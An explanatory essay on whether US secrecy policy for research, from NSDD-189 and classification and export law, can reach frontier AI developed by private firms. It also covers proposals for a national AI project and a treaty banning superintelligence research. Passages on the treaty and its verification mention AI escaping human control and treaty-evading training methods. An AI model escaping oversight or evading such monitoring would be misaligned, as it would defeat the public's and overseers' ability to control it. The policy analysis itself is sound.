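# Does the "few high walls" principle fit privately developed frontier AI?

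## What is the "few high walls" principle, and what did it assume?

"Few high walls" is the principle that a government should strictly guard a small number of clearly defined secrets and leave everything else open. It has guided US policy on scientific research since September 1985, when President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, research that scientists would ordinarily publish stays unrestricted unless a federal agency classifies it.

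Reagan's administration wrote the rule for work that the federal government funded at universities and laboratories. The most capable AI models, often called frontier models, now come from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish little about how they build them. Whether the rule suits these companies depends partly on what the administration assumed in the 1980s.

### The basic terms

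Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work may see it. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by a National Academies expert panel, called classification the most stringent control available, because it bars all unauthorised access. According to *Security Classification of Information*, classified information in most democracies falls mainly into five areas: military operations, weapons technology, diplomacy, intelligence and cryptology. In the United States, a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it.

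Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a foreign country or person. The two main sets of controls in the United States are the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover many products with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons. Both also cover technical data, which an exporter can transfer in a conversation as well as in a document.

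When a university or company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) describes a proposal that would have required universities to get a licence before foreign students used certain equipment, if the students would learn how it worked by modifying or maintaining it.

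Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. The weights are stored in computer files, so someone can steal them by copying the files. An algorithmic insight is knowledge about how to design or train models better. It often fits in a few pages, and an engineer can remember it and take it to a new employer.

### The Corson panel

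In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was arming itself with American technology. The Pentagon was pulling papers from scientific conferences, including nearly 150 just days before a meeting in San Diego. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. In *What price security?*, Corson described a panel of 19 that included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former under secretary of defense, university presidents, technology executives and two lawyers. All of them obtained security clearances, and six heard intelligence briefings at the highest level. They concluded unanimously that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a damaging scale, but chiefly through equipment purchases, illegal trade, espionage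 and third countries. Officials showed the panel no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a loss critical to national security.

The panel therefore recommended that the government place no restriction of any kind on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. It is moving fast, with little time between basic science and application.
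2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of production.
3. Its transfer would bring the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is its only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

A technology stayed open if it failed any one of the conditions. The National Academies panel gave two examples. Research on monoclonal antibodies was advancing quickly and might soon find applications, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but it was a mature field that changed slowly, and the Soviet Union would have gained little from it in the near term.

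A technology that met all four conditions did not automatically become secret. The panel advised the government to consider classification where research it supported would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. That left a handful of "gray areas", sensitive fields where basic research was hard to separate from application. Part of microelectronics was the most visible example. The panel proposed written agreements for these areas, with at most two restrictions. The government could bar nationals of designated countries from taking a direct part in a project it funded, though it could not keep them out of the building or the classroom. It could also ask to see certain manuscripts when the author sent them to a publisher, and would then have 60 days to seek changes, but could not order them. The panel wanted these terms in the research contract so that researchers knew of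 them beforehand, and it opposed using export regulations for gray areas in government-funded university research. It also asked the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed.

These proposals reflect the panel's judgement that published science rarely had direct military application and that the valuable part was know-how, the practical "recipe" an engineer uses to turn a principle into a product. People seldom learn that from a paper or a short conversation; they learn it by working alongside those who have it. The panel therefore worried about foreign visitors who joined a research team for an extended period, and hardly at all about those who attended a lecture. Wallerstein (2003), in *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"*, still considered this the critical point two decades after he had served on the panel's staff.

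### From the panel's advice to NSDD-189

The grey areas proved unworkable at the Pentagon. In March 1984 defence officials proposed three levels of control over papers from research they funded. Under the strictest, for "sensitive" applied research, the department would see a paper 90 days before submission and could prevent its publication. The presidents of Stanford, MIT and Caltech wrote that their universities could not accept contracts requiring government approval to publish. Some Pentagon officials had objections too. According to Physics Today's *Pentagon lowers heat on science secrecy—maybe*, published that July, Under Secretary Richard DeLauer thought the word "sensitive" was so vague that contract officers might apply it too broadly. His colleague Leo Young called the panel's criteria "excellent conceptually but impractical" for the officials who would have to use them.

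At a House hearing on 24 May 1984, Edith Martin, DeLauer's deputy for research, read out a draft policy that made classification the only control. Corson told the same hearing that if agencies kept widening the grey areas, the only workable system might be one in which research was either completely open or classified. He was not enthusiastic about such a system, and predicted that officials would still worry about leaks from open research and would turn to export regulations. MIT's president, Paul Gray, regretted that the Pentagon had passed over what he considered "a workable middle ground".

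Much of Martin's draft reappears in NSDD-189, the 1985 White House directive formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive is short and has three parts.

The opening part sets the scope as federally funded fundamental research at "colleges, universities, and laboratories". The rest depends on its definition of fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The White House contrasted this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design, production and product use, where people ordinarily restrict results for commercial or security reasons. The test is therefore what researchers normally do with their findings, regardless of the subject or whether the work is basic or applied. Lewis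 Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, thought that the policy in principle also covered non-proprietary research in corporate laboratories, as he wrote in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (November 1985).

The background section that follows covers the Soviet threat and the Corson panel's finding that universities were a minor source of leaks. It also warns that a "more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry work more closely together.

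The last part sets out the policy, beginning with a general commitment that the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The next clause provides that where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, the control mechanism "is classification". Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant, contract or cooperative agreement, and must review its awards periodically. Because the decision comes before the award, a university can read the terms and turn the money down, as Branscomb expected many campuses to do.

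In the directive's final clause, the White House ruled out any restriction on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Branscomb called this exception a second, more subtle "out" that would need watching, because Congress had already given agencies power over unclassified information through the export control laws. His concern was justified. According to COGR, an association of research universities, legislation of the late 1990s, notably on satellite technology, extended the arms-export rules to activities that universities had thought exempt. The Pentagon has nonetheless reaffirmed the directive. In a 2010 memorandum reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2010), Under Secretary Ashton Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" of control and told programme managers to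 keep their research clear of export restrictions. But Carter added regulations and executive orders to Reagan's exception for statutes.

Harold Relyea, in the book *Silencing Science*, considered the directive an imperfect reflection of the Corson report, as the Federation of American Scientists noted after Corson's death. The clearest difference is that NSDD-189 omits the middle category, the "low fences" that Corson's panel wanted alongside a few high walls. The directive provides only for the walls, although its statutes clause allows other restrictions set by law.

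### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "high walls" does not appear in NSDD-189. The panel's executive summary and list of recommendations also contain no reference to walls or fences. The closest wording in its conclusions is the advice that the government should ensure necessary secrets are "classified strictly and guarded carefully".

An early version of the phrase appeared in the July 1984 issue of Physics Today, which quoted an informal follow-up to the Corson report by Wallerstein and Lawrence McCray, both on the academy's staff. They credited the panel with advocating "tall fences around narrow areas". In the same sentence, the magazine summarised their complaint as one about a government throwing up walls around much of science, so walls were the thing to avoid. Somebody may have used the phrase earlier, and it is unclear who changed "fences" to "walls". "High walls around narrow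 areas" is now the common description of the policy.

### Five assumptions

Neither the panel nor the White House drew up a list of assumptions. The five below are an interpretation of the two documents.

1. The government pays for the work and can set terms in advance. An agency can decide on classification before an award only if there is an award. The panel did consider research outside government contracts, in the National Academies' *Improving the Current System*, a later chapter of its report, and judged the danger there hypothetical. Firms would keep valuable results from competitors anyway, it reasoned, most research of near-term military relevance ran on government contracts, and researchers who knew of a genuine security concern would respond to it. The point about contracts described the economy of 1982 and could cease to be true. Corson also admitted that the panel had left important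 questions about industry untouched, such as how to treat a multinational company with laboratories abroad.

2. Publication is the default. Universities had never built broad controls on access to their work, so secrecy was a departure from normal practice that somebody had to justify. The definition of fundamental research has this habit built into it. Where researchers do not ordinarily publish, there is little for the directive to protect.

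3. The sensitive part is narrow and recognisable. The panel conceded that it could not specify the sensitive areas "with precision" and offered its four conditions instead. Officials of the time found it hard to keep any such list short. The Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List ran to about 700 pages, and a draft included solar-cell techniques and magnet materials in ordinary commercial use around the world. NSDD-189 also requires an agency to judge sensitivity before the research has begun, although periodic review gives it a second chance. Corson acknowledged the difficulty when he defended advance contract terms: something might always come up that nobody had foreseen.

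4. A wall can hold, at least for a while. The panel had no faith in permanent secrecy. Leaks were inevitable, it thought, and other scientists would make the same discoveries in time. Its example was the atomic bomb, whose use told every competent physicist that such a weapon was possible and a good deal about how it worked. "The most important fact about a technology is probably its very existence", the National Academies panel concluded. On this view a wall buys time, which explains why two of the four conditions concern near-term advantage and other sources of supply. If a rival can soon get the same knowledge elsewhere, the wall imposes its costs and protects very little.

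5. Openness brings the country more than it loses. The panel called its strategy "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security through secrecy. Open publication exposes errors to expert review, lets researchers build on the newest results, and sometimes supplies the answer to a problem in a quite different field. Secrecy can also drive the best scientists and students away from the very subjects that matter most to defence. As evidence the panel pointed to the transistor: the free spread of information about it in the early 1950s had, it argued, led to American superiority in electronics and computing. It accepted that Soviet readers would learn from open research too. The risk was tolerable because American firms and the American military could develop new technology faster, while Soviet weapons designers were conservative and the secrecy of their own system cut them off from Soviet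 scientists. That is a judgement about one adversary, and against a rival that could apply new research as quickly as the United States the balance might come out differently.

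## Do these rules reach research inside a private AI company?

The Corson panel saw little danger in research outside government contracts, but frontier AI is mainly privately funded. In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz contrasts frontier AI with nuclear weapons, microprocessors and the internet, which were developed largely under the Defense Department. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists for 2025, companies made 87, or 91.6%. Universities made one on their own and five with companies. The research group Epoch AI chooses the models for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation, so the list covers only prominent models.

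Spending on research alone is harder to isolate. Quartz, reporting on the same index, put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, which pays for much besides research. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry at its national laboratories, according to CSIS. This is only one federal programme, but a hundred of that size would still come to about a twentieth of the private total. The gap may be widening, as Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a tracker updated in November 2026, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year.

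Companies once published much of their AI research. For a decade they recruited academics by promising them they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (early 2024). After ChatGPT's release, the top firms began asking staff to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026), the Financial Times revealed in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Science* has since run a news story headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research", which the blog (Roughly) Daily reprinted in part.

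Developers have also become less likely to release training code. According to Stanford HAI, they withheld it for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four, whereas in 2020 the numbers were about equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, or how much data and time went into training them. The total number of AI publications is still rising, so the decline in disclosure is concentrated among the developers of the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

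### Research the directive leaves out

NSDD-189 offers little to a privately funded laboratory that keeps its results proprietary. Lewis Branscomb read the policy more broadly, as also covering non-proprietary corporate research, and his reading gets some support from the fact that the White House left the words "federally funded" out of its general commitment to openness. But his reading would help only a company that publishes. A training method that a company keeps to itself falls outside the directive's definition, whoever paid for the work, so the company gets no promise of openness. The directive also gives the government no means of controlling the method, because its classification clause applies only to federally funded research.

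### The ownership rule for classification

An agency that wanted to classify the method anyway would have to rely on the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the basis of the classification system. The order still appears to be in force. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes the system as running almost entirely on executive order and links to the National Archives' page for the current one.

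An official may classify information under the order only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they have designated in writing have it, so a company cannot classify its own work.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight categories.
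4. The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A better way to train models could plausibly fit two of the eight categories, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the one that includes the capabilities of systems. But the condition about ownership and control puts a private company's discovery outside the rules.

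The Obama administration also built that condition into the definition of "information", so it governs the rest of the order. Under one clause, for example, contractors and grantees who come up with something they think should be classified must protect it and promptly send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Because "information" means only what the government owns, controls or has had produced, the clause doesn't cover a discovery that a contractor makes with its own money on a separate project.

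A president could delete the ownership rule by issuing another order, but that alone would achieve little, because the existing order's sanctions apply to federal employees and to agencies' contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Most are penalties an employer or customer could impose, such as reprimand, suspension without pay, removal and loss of access to classified material. A company with no such tie to the government has little to lose under them. The government would need a statute to bind that company. Congress has passed two that reach privately owned information, the Atomic Energy Act and the law on secrecy orders for patent applications.

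### What the export rules exclude

Export controls apply to technology that a company developed with its own money. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, exclude published information under section 734.7 and the results of fundamental research under section 734.8. Neither exclusion depends on federal funding.

Section 734.7 covers technology and software that is already public. The University of North Florida's *Exclusions & Exemptions from Export Controls* says this includes publication in print, electronic or any other media available for general distribution. Under the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, authors can also send a draft they intend to publish to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication.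 Under the 2024 edition of the Code, so do files that a computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a firearm.

BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (the current Section 734.8) excludes the results of fundamental research from the regulations, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. BIS defines fundamental research much as NSDD-189 does, but adds that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it.

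A company can therefore use the exclusion. Under a BIS note to the rule, once a "researcher, institution or company" decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the regulations if they are otherwise the kind of technology covered. Secrecy thus takes a company's research out of NSDD-189 but can bring it under export law.

Much then depends on what counts as a restriction. BIS allows temporary delays to protect patent rights, and it lets sponsors check that a paper does not reveal proprietary information they supplied. An embargo like DeepMind's, meant to deny competitors an advantage, resembles neither. If an American company adopted one, its papers would probably be subject to the regulations for only six months, since the exclusion returns once all restrictions have expired. Outside evaluators' work should stay excluded from the regulations if the company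 sponsoring it only checks for its own trade secrets, but probably not if the company can veto their findings.

The exclusion also covers only what the research produces. If a company lends unpublished training code to a university team, the code is still subject to the regulations even though the team's findings are not.

Whether a technology subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Many items under the regulations can go to most countries without one. The Commerce Department can tighten the rules by adding a technology to its control list or by writing to a particular company, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted Anthropic's models.

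### One discovery in four settings

Suppose researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, and can explain it in five pages. The government's options depend on who paid for the work and whether the researchers intend to publish it.

**A university team makes the discovery under a federal grant.** The funding agency may restrict the result by classifying it. One could argue that the result isn't "produced for" the government, since a grant supports the recipient's own research. But the order mentions grantees several times, which suggests that its drafters expected some grantees' work to qualify.

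The agency would still have to justify classifying the work. The Obama administration barred the classification of basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security", and told officials not to classify when they had significant doubt about the need. An official could argue that the method would let a rival train stronger military systems on fewer chips. But the method would also make every other kind of model cheaper to train, and its link to any particular weapon would be remote. If the agency leaves the work unclassified, the team can publish, and foreign students can take part without an export licence. The university could lose that freedom if it accepted another sponsor's restrictions on publication.

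If a company makes the discovery with its own money and plans to publish it, none of these instruments lets the government stop publication. Officials cannot classify the method, because the government neither owns nor controls it, and the export exclusions apply both before and after publication. If the company voluntarily shows the government a draft, BIS still treats the research as intended for publication, as long as the company releases it in line with that review. Only the company can hold the paper back, and it can change its mind about publishing at any time before release.

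**A company makes the discovery and keeps it as a trade secret.** The company can restrict it through confidentiality agreements, limits on staff access and lawsuits under trade secret law. The government still cannot classify it, but the Commerce Department can now apply export controls. If the method needs a licence for a certain country, the company must get one before sending it there or explaining it to an employee from that country in its California office.

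These controls would leave a large gap if the aim were to keep the method secret. They do not stop the company from sharing the method with any number of Americans or require the company to guard it well. The company could also end the control by publishing, since the exclusion for published information has no exception for training methods. A rival abroad could then read the five pages. Keeping the method secret is therefore the company's choice, and it will presumably give its commercial interest more weight than the national interest.

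If a company makes the discovery under a Pentagon contract, the method is "produced for" the government, so the Pentagon may classify it if it meets the other conditions. Once the method is classified, employees would need clearances to work on it, and the company would face sanctions for disclosing it, even through negligence.

If the Pentagon does not classify the work, its power to restrict it depends on the type of contract. For fundamental research, Ashton Carter's 2010 memorandum rules out most other restrictions. *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research* (Aftergood, 2010) reports that Carter also told managers not to run such projects in a way that limits publication or the involvement of foreign researchers. In a contract to develop a product, however, the Pentagon can reserve the right to review papers and withhold permission to publish, or it can bar foreign nationals from the work.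 The export exclusion does not apply while such terms remain unmet. Under a similar condition in the State Department's arms-export rules, which Oklahoma State University quotes, research does not count as fundamental if the government funds it and attaches specific controls on access and dissemination.

### What contracts can and cannot control

Of the four settings, the Pentagon contract gives the government by far the most power over a company's discovery. But the company has to agree to the contract first, and classification then covers only the work it does for the government. If its engineers had found the training method a year earlier on a commercial project, signing a contract would not by itself make the method government information.

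A similar limit applies when agencies run a company's model on their own machines. Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, uses OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS. On a classified network, an agency controls who can use the model and what leaves the system. If the model summarises a secret document, the summary is secret too, because under the executive order a restatement of classified information stays classified. A version the agency trained further on secret data would probably qualify for classification as well, since the government would have produced it and someone might be able to extract the data.

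The original weights are a harder case. OpenAI holds the same numbers on its own servers and sells access to them. An agency might argue that its copy is "under the control" of the government, and the order's 47 definitions do not include one for "control". But on that reading, an agency could classify almost any commercial product by buying it. Even if the agency classified its own copy, it is hard to see how that would give it authority over the company's original.

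The government can also impose conditions on AI companies as a customer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the national security agencies. Its main demand, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, is that no company may disable, degrade or materially modify a system in government use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. They must also quickly take on several competing suppliers to avoid depending on any one. In return, companies get lucrative contracts, shared intelligence about threats, and help against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs.

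These terms mostly concern how the government uses the finished product. As Nguyen and Horowitz describe them, they would not stop a company from publishing a training method or require it to hide one. An agency could ask for a contractual promise not to publish, and a company that wanted the business might agree. It could also refuse, as Anthropic refused a different demand, that the Pentagon be allowed to use its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not drop its limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

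That is a serious penalty, but it also hurts the government. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, describes AI as a technology the government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Ending a contract also ends any control over research that the contract provided. The company keeps its weights and methods, and any promise to keep new discoveries secret would normally no longer cover its later work.

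## Who wants atomic-style controls on AI, and what is their case?

Outside a government contract, an AI company largely decides for itself how well to guard its discoveries and whether to publish them. Two camps, both drawing on the history of the atomic bomb, want to take that decision away from companies. One wants to keep American AI research secret so that China cannot catch up. The other wants governments to forbid some research so that nobody builds a dangerous AI.

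### Secrecy to keep a lead over China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He thought AI could match human researchers by about 2027 and far surpass them soon afterwards, and that whichever country was ahead would gain a decisive military advantage. He believed the leading American laboratories had roughly the security of an ordinary technology startup, so a determined intelligence service could steal what it wanted.

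Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both model weights and algorithmic insights. The weights would matter most once the models became powerful enough to be worth a major theft. He argued that the insights needed protection immediately because companies were already developing the methods that would lead to human-level AI.

He doubted that any private company could withstand a foreign state's spies without government help. He wanted researchers to work in secure rooms, with security clearances, strict vetting and monitoring, and access only to the information they needed. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks. He expected the government to be running a national project by 2027 or 2028, with the laboratories working for it much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon. Officials would then presumably decide what was secret, and staff who leaked it would face the usual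 penalties for disclosing classified information.

The government could classify a national project's work without a new category of secret, because it would have paid for and directed that work. But a university team or a company outside the project could find the project's methods independently and publish them. To stop them, the government would need something like the Atomic Energy Act's rule for nuclear weapons information, often called "born secret".

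In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general abilities. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang share the commission's worry about China but argued against such a programme in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They warned that rivals would see a bid for dominance as a threat and might sabotage it, though they also wanted strong protection for model weights. The Manhattan Project comparison was still influential in September 2026, when Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course.

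AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) looks at what such a project would involve. It draws on a report from the research organisation RAND that sets out five levels of security for AI models. The fifth level would have to stop intelligence services that have more than 1,000 staff and can spend years hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with hardware. The most straightforward way to protect the weights would be a fortress-like data centre with armed guards and its own isolated servers. Staff would need background checks, which can take months or years, and some might have to take a polygraph. Sensitive decisions might need two authorised people to agree, a rule that the National Security Agency adopted after Edward Snowden's leaks.

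Sella Nevo, who led the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models, because most laboratory work does not require read access to the full weights. That is close to the "few high walls" principle, since the strictest protection would cover only one set of files. Aschenbrenner's plan is much broader because it also covers insights. Most of a laboratory's researchers know some of these, so nearly all of them would need clearances.

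### A ban on the research itself

The second camp's main proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. The institute expects superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if it is built with anything like current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

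The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some near-frontier models of 2025 exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

A cap on computing would not work for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Training time on sixteen H100s would fall from about two years to about a week, and no inspector would be monitoring those chips. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models,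 cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs;
2. methods for training a model across scattered sites or otherwise escaping the limits;
3. advances in making AI chips;
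4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay open as long as it did not advance general abilities. The authors hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". That seems an understatement, since the first item alone covers much of what research staff at a frontier laboratory do.

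An international office, the Research Controls division, would decide which research to restrict. Each member country would have a representative there. The division would label restricted research either "controlled", which scientists could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The division could revise the categories as the field changed.

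Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a private person can create secret nuclear information, even by accident, though they acknowledge that the rule's constitutionality remains unresolved. They conclude that somebody must tell researchers where the boundary lies, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to do this for AI and to run a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. An engineer who stumbled on a much cheaper training method would presumably have to report it through that system and not publish it.

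The draft leaves penalties to each country but requires them to be strong enough to deter. It mentions the fines and imprisonment in the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. A footnote suggests that governments explore whether deliberately seeking superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth" could become a crime against humanity.

Enforcing such a ban would be difficult. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. But larger experiments are easier to spot, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. The number of people able to advance the frontier is also small, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands.

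Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance or make evasion harder, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI tools that scan a company's code, auditors stationed in laboratories, review of papers before publication, and sting operations. He considers prison sentences plausible and estimates that outlawing the research would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls that figure speculative, and it depends on researchers believing they would be caught. He also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research. Monitoring these systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but they are easier to copy and harder to detect.

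### The argument from public harm

Both camps distrust a company's own judgement about what to protect. The case for an atomic-style rule on private research can be set out in four steps:

1. If a dangerous model or method leaks, most of the harm falls on the public. The company counts only its own losses, so it spends too little on prevention.
2. The government cannot classify what it does not own or control.
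3. Voluntary secrecy ends when the company chooses to publish.
4. The duty of secrecy must therefore attach to the information itself, whoever holds it.

The first step is a standard economic argument about costs that fall on other people. Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $50 billion in cyberattacks. Security that cost $5 billion and prevented the theft would be worthwhile for the country, but the company would lose $3 billion by buying it. These numbers are invented, and the real gap could be smaller, because weights and methods are among a company's most valuable assets. The Corson panel relied on companies' self-interest when it assumed firms would hide valuable results from competitors. But security good enough to stop a competitor, which must worry about lawsuits, may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

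The second and third steps describe current law fairly well. The fourth is the weak one, at least for weights. A company knows which servers hold its weights, so Congress could order the company to guard them properly and fine it for failing. That would deal with the underspending without making the weights a state secret. Congress could separately forbid companies to release certain weights.

Unlike weights, a training method can be discovered independently. Even if one company keeps a cheaper method perfectly secret, a second team may find it a few months later, and that team has no obligation to the first company. Only a rule that covers the information itself, whoever discovers it, would bind both. The argument for "born secret" is therefore stronger for algorithmic insights than for weights. But insights are also harder to contain, and an American rule would not bind a team in Beijing.

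### Where the two camps conflict

The second camp needs more than secrecy because it fears what the developer itself might build. A company could prevent every leak and still create a superintelligence it cannot control. Scher lists a government working in secret first among the groups most likely to break a research ban, and gives the example of "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI" (artificial superintelligence). If Aschenbrenner's national project continued under the treaty, it would be the kind of project the inspectors were looking for.

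The inspections would also undo much of the secrecy that the first camp wants. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and both countries would provide auditors for high-risk organisations. Each government would make controlled research available to an office in which the other had a representative. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead in AI and risks leaking sensitive information, both of which Aschenbrenner's measures are meant to prevent.

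The camps draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. People who want to win the race see such a narrow lead as a reason to lock down the laboratories, while those who drafted the treaty conclude that a halt has to include China.

Both camps would welcome a law against publishing powerful training methods, but they would need different exceptions. The first camp would let cleared Americans continue the research but forbid them to show it to Chinese officials. The second would stop most of those Americans from doing the research and give the inspectors access.

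### Andreessen's account

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that officials in Joe Biden's administration were ready to classify parts of AI research. In July, Fortune (2024) reported the claim, which he made on a podcast where he and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump. The two men said they had warned the administration that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its uses, could mean banning certain kinds of mathematics. By Andreessen's account, which he called "verbatim", officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, could do so again, and would "classify any area of math" that seemed to lead in a bad direction.

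Mind Matters quotes another version, in which the exchange is about how anyone could control open-source AI. In it, the officials say that they classified areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for maths or AI if they needed to. The substance is the same, but the wording is conditional and milder, so at least one version is not an exact quotation. Neither version names who was speaking for the government.

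Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disputed a related claim by Andreessen, that the Biden administration wanted to allow only a few large AI companies and control them. "I don't think it's true," Altman said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with officials and other companies and had never heard such a plan. His account does not settle whether someone made the remark about classification. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported that in March 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to a video of Andreessen criticising the Biden administration's AI plans. Sacks had not served under Biden, so his reply adds little evidence.

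Andreessen says he was there, but he also invests in AI startups and was explaining why he supported Biden's opponent. An official may well have said something like this in an argument, but it never became public policy. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and it did not classify AI research.

### Nuclear-style oversight without secrecy

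Some proposals unrelated to classification also compare AI to nuclear technology. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI the way the United States treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. Government agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI.

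Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models. They would check whether each model was safe from theft and misuse. Defence contractors would have to tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

Like the argument for secrecy, the plan starts from the complaint that companies too often put profits ahead of the public's safety. But it would require companies to protect their models and report their risks. Nothing in the framework would make a training method secret or stop a company from publishing one. The hazard scale would also be public.

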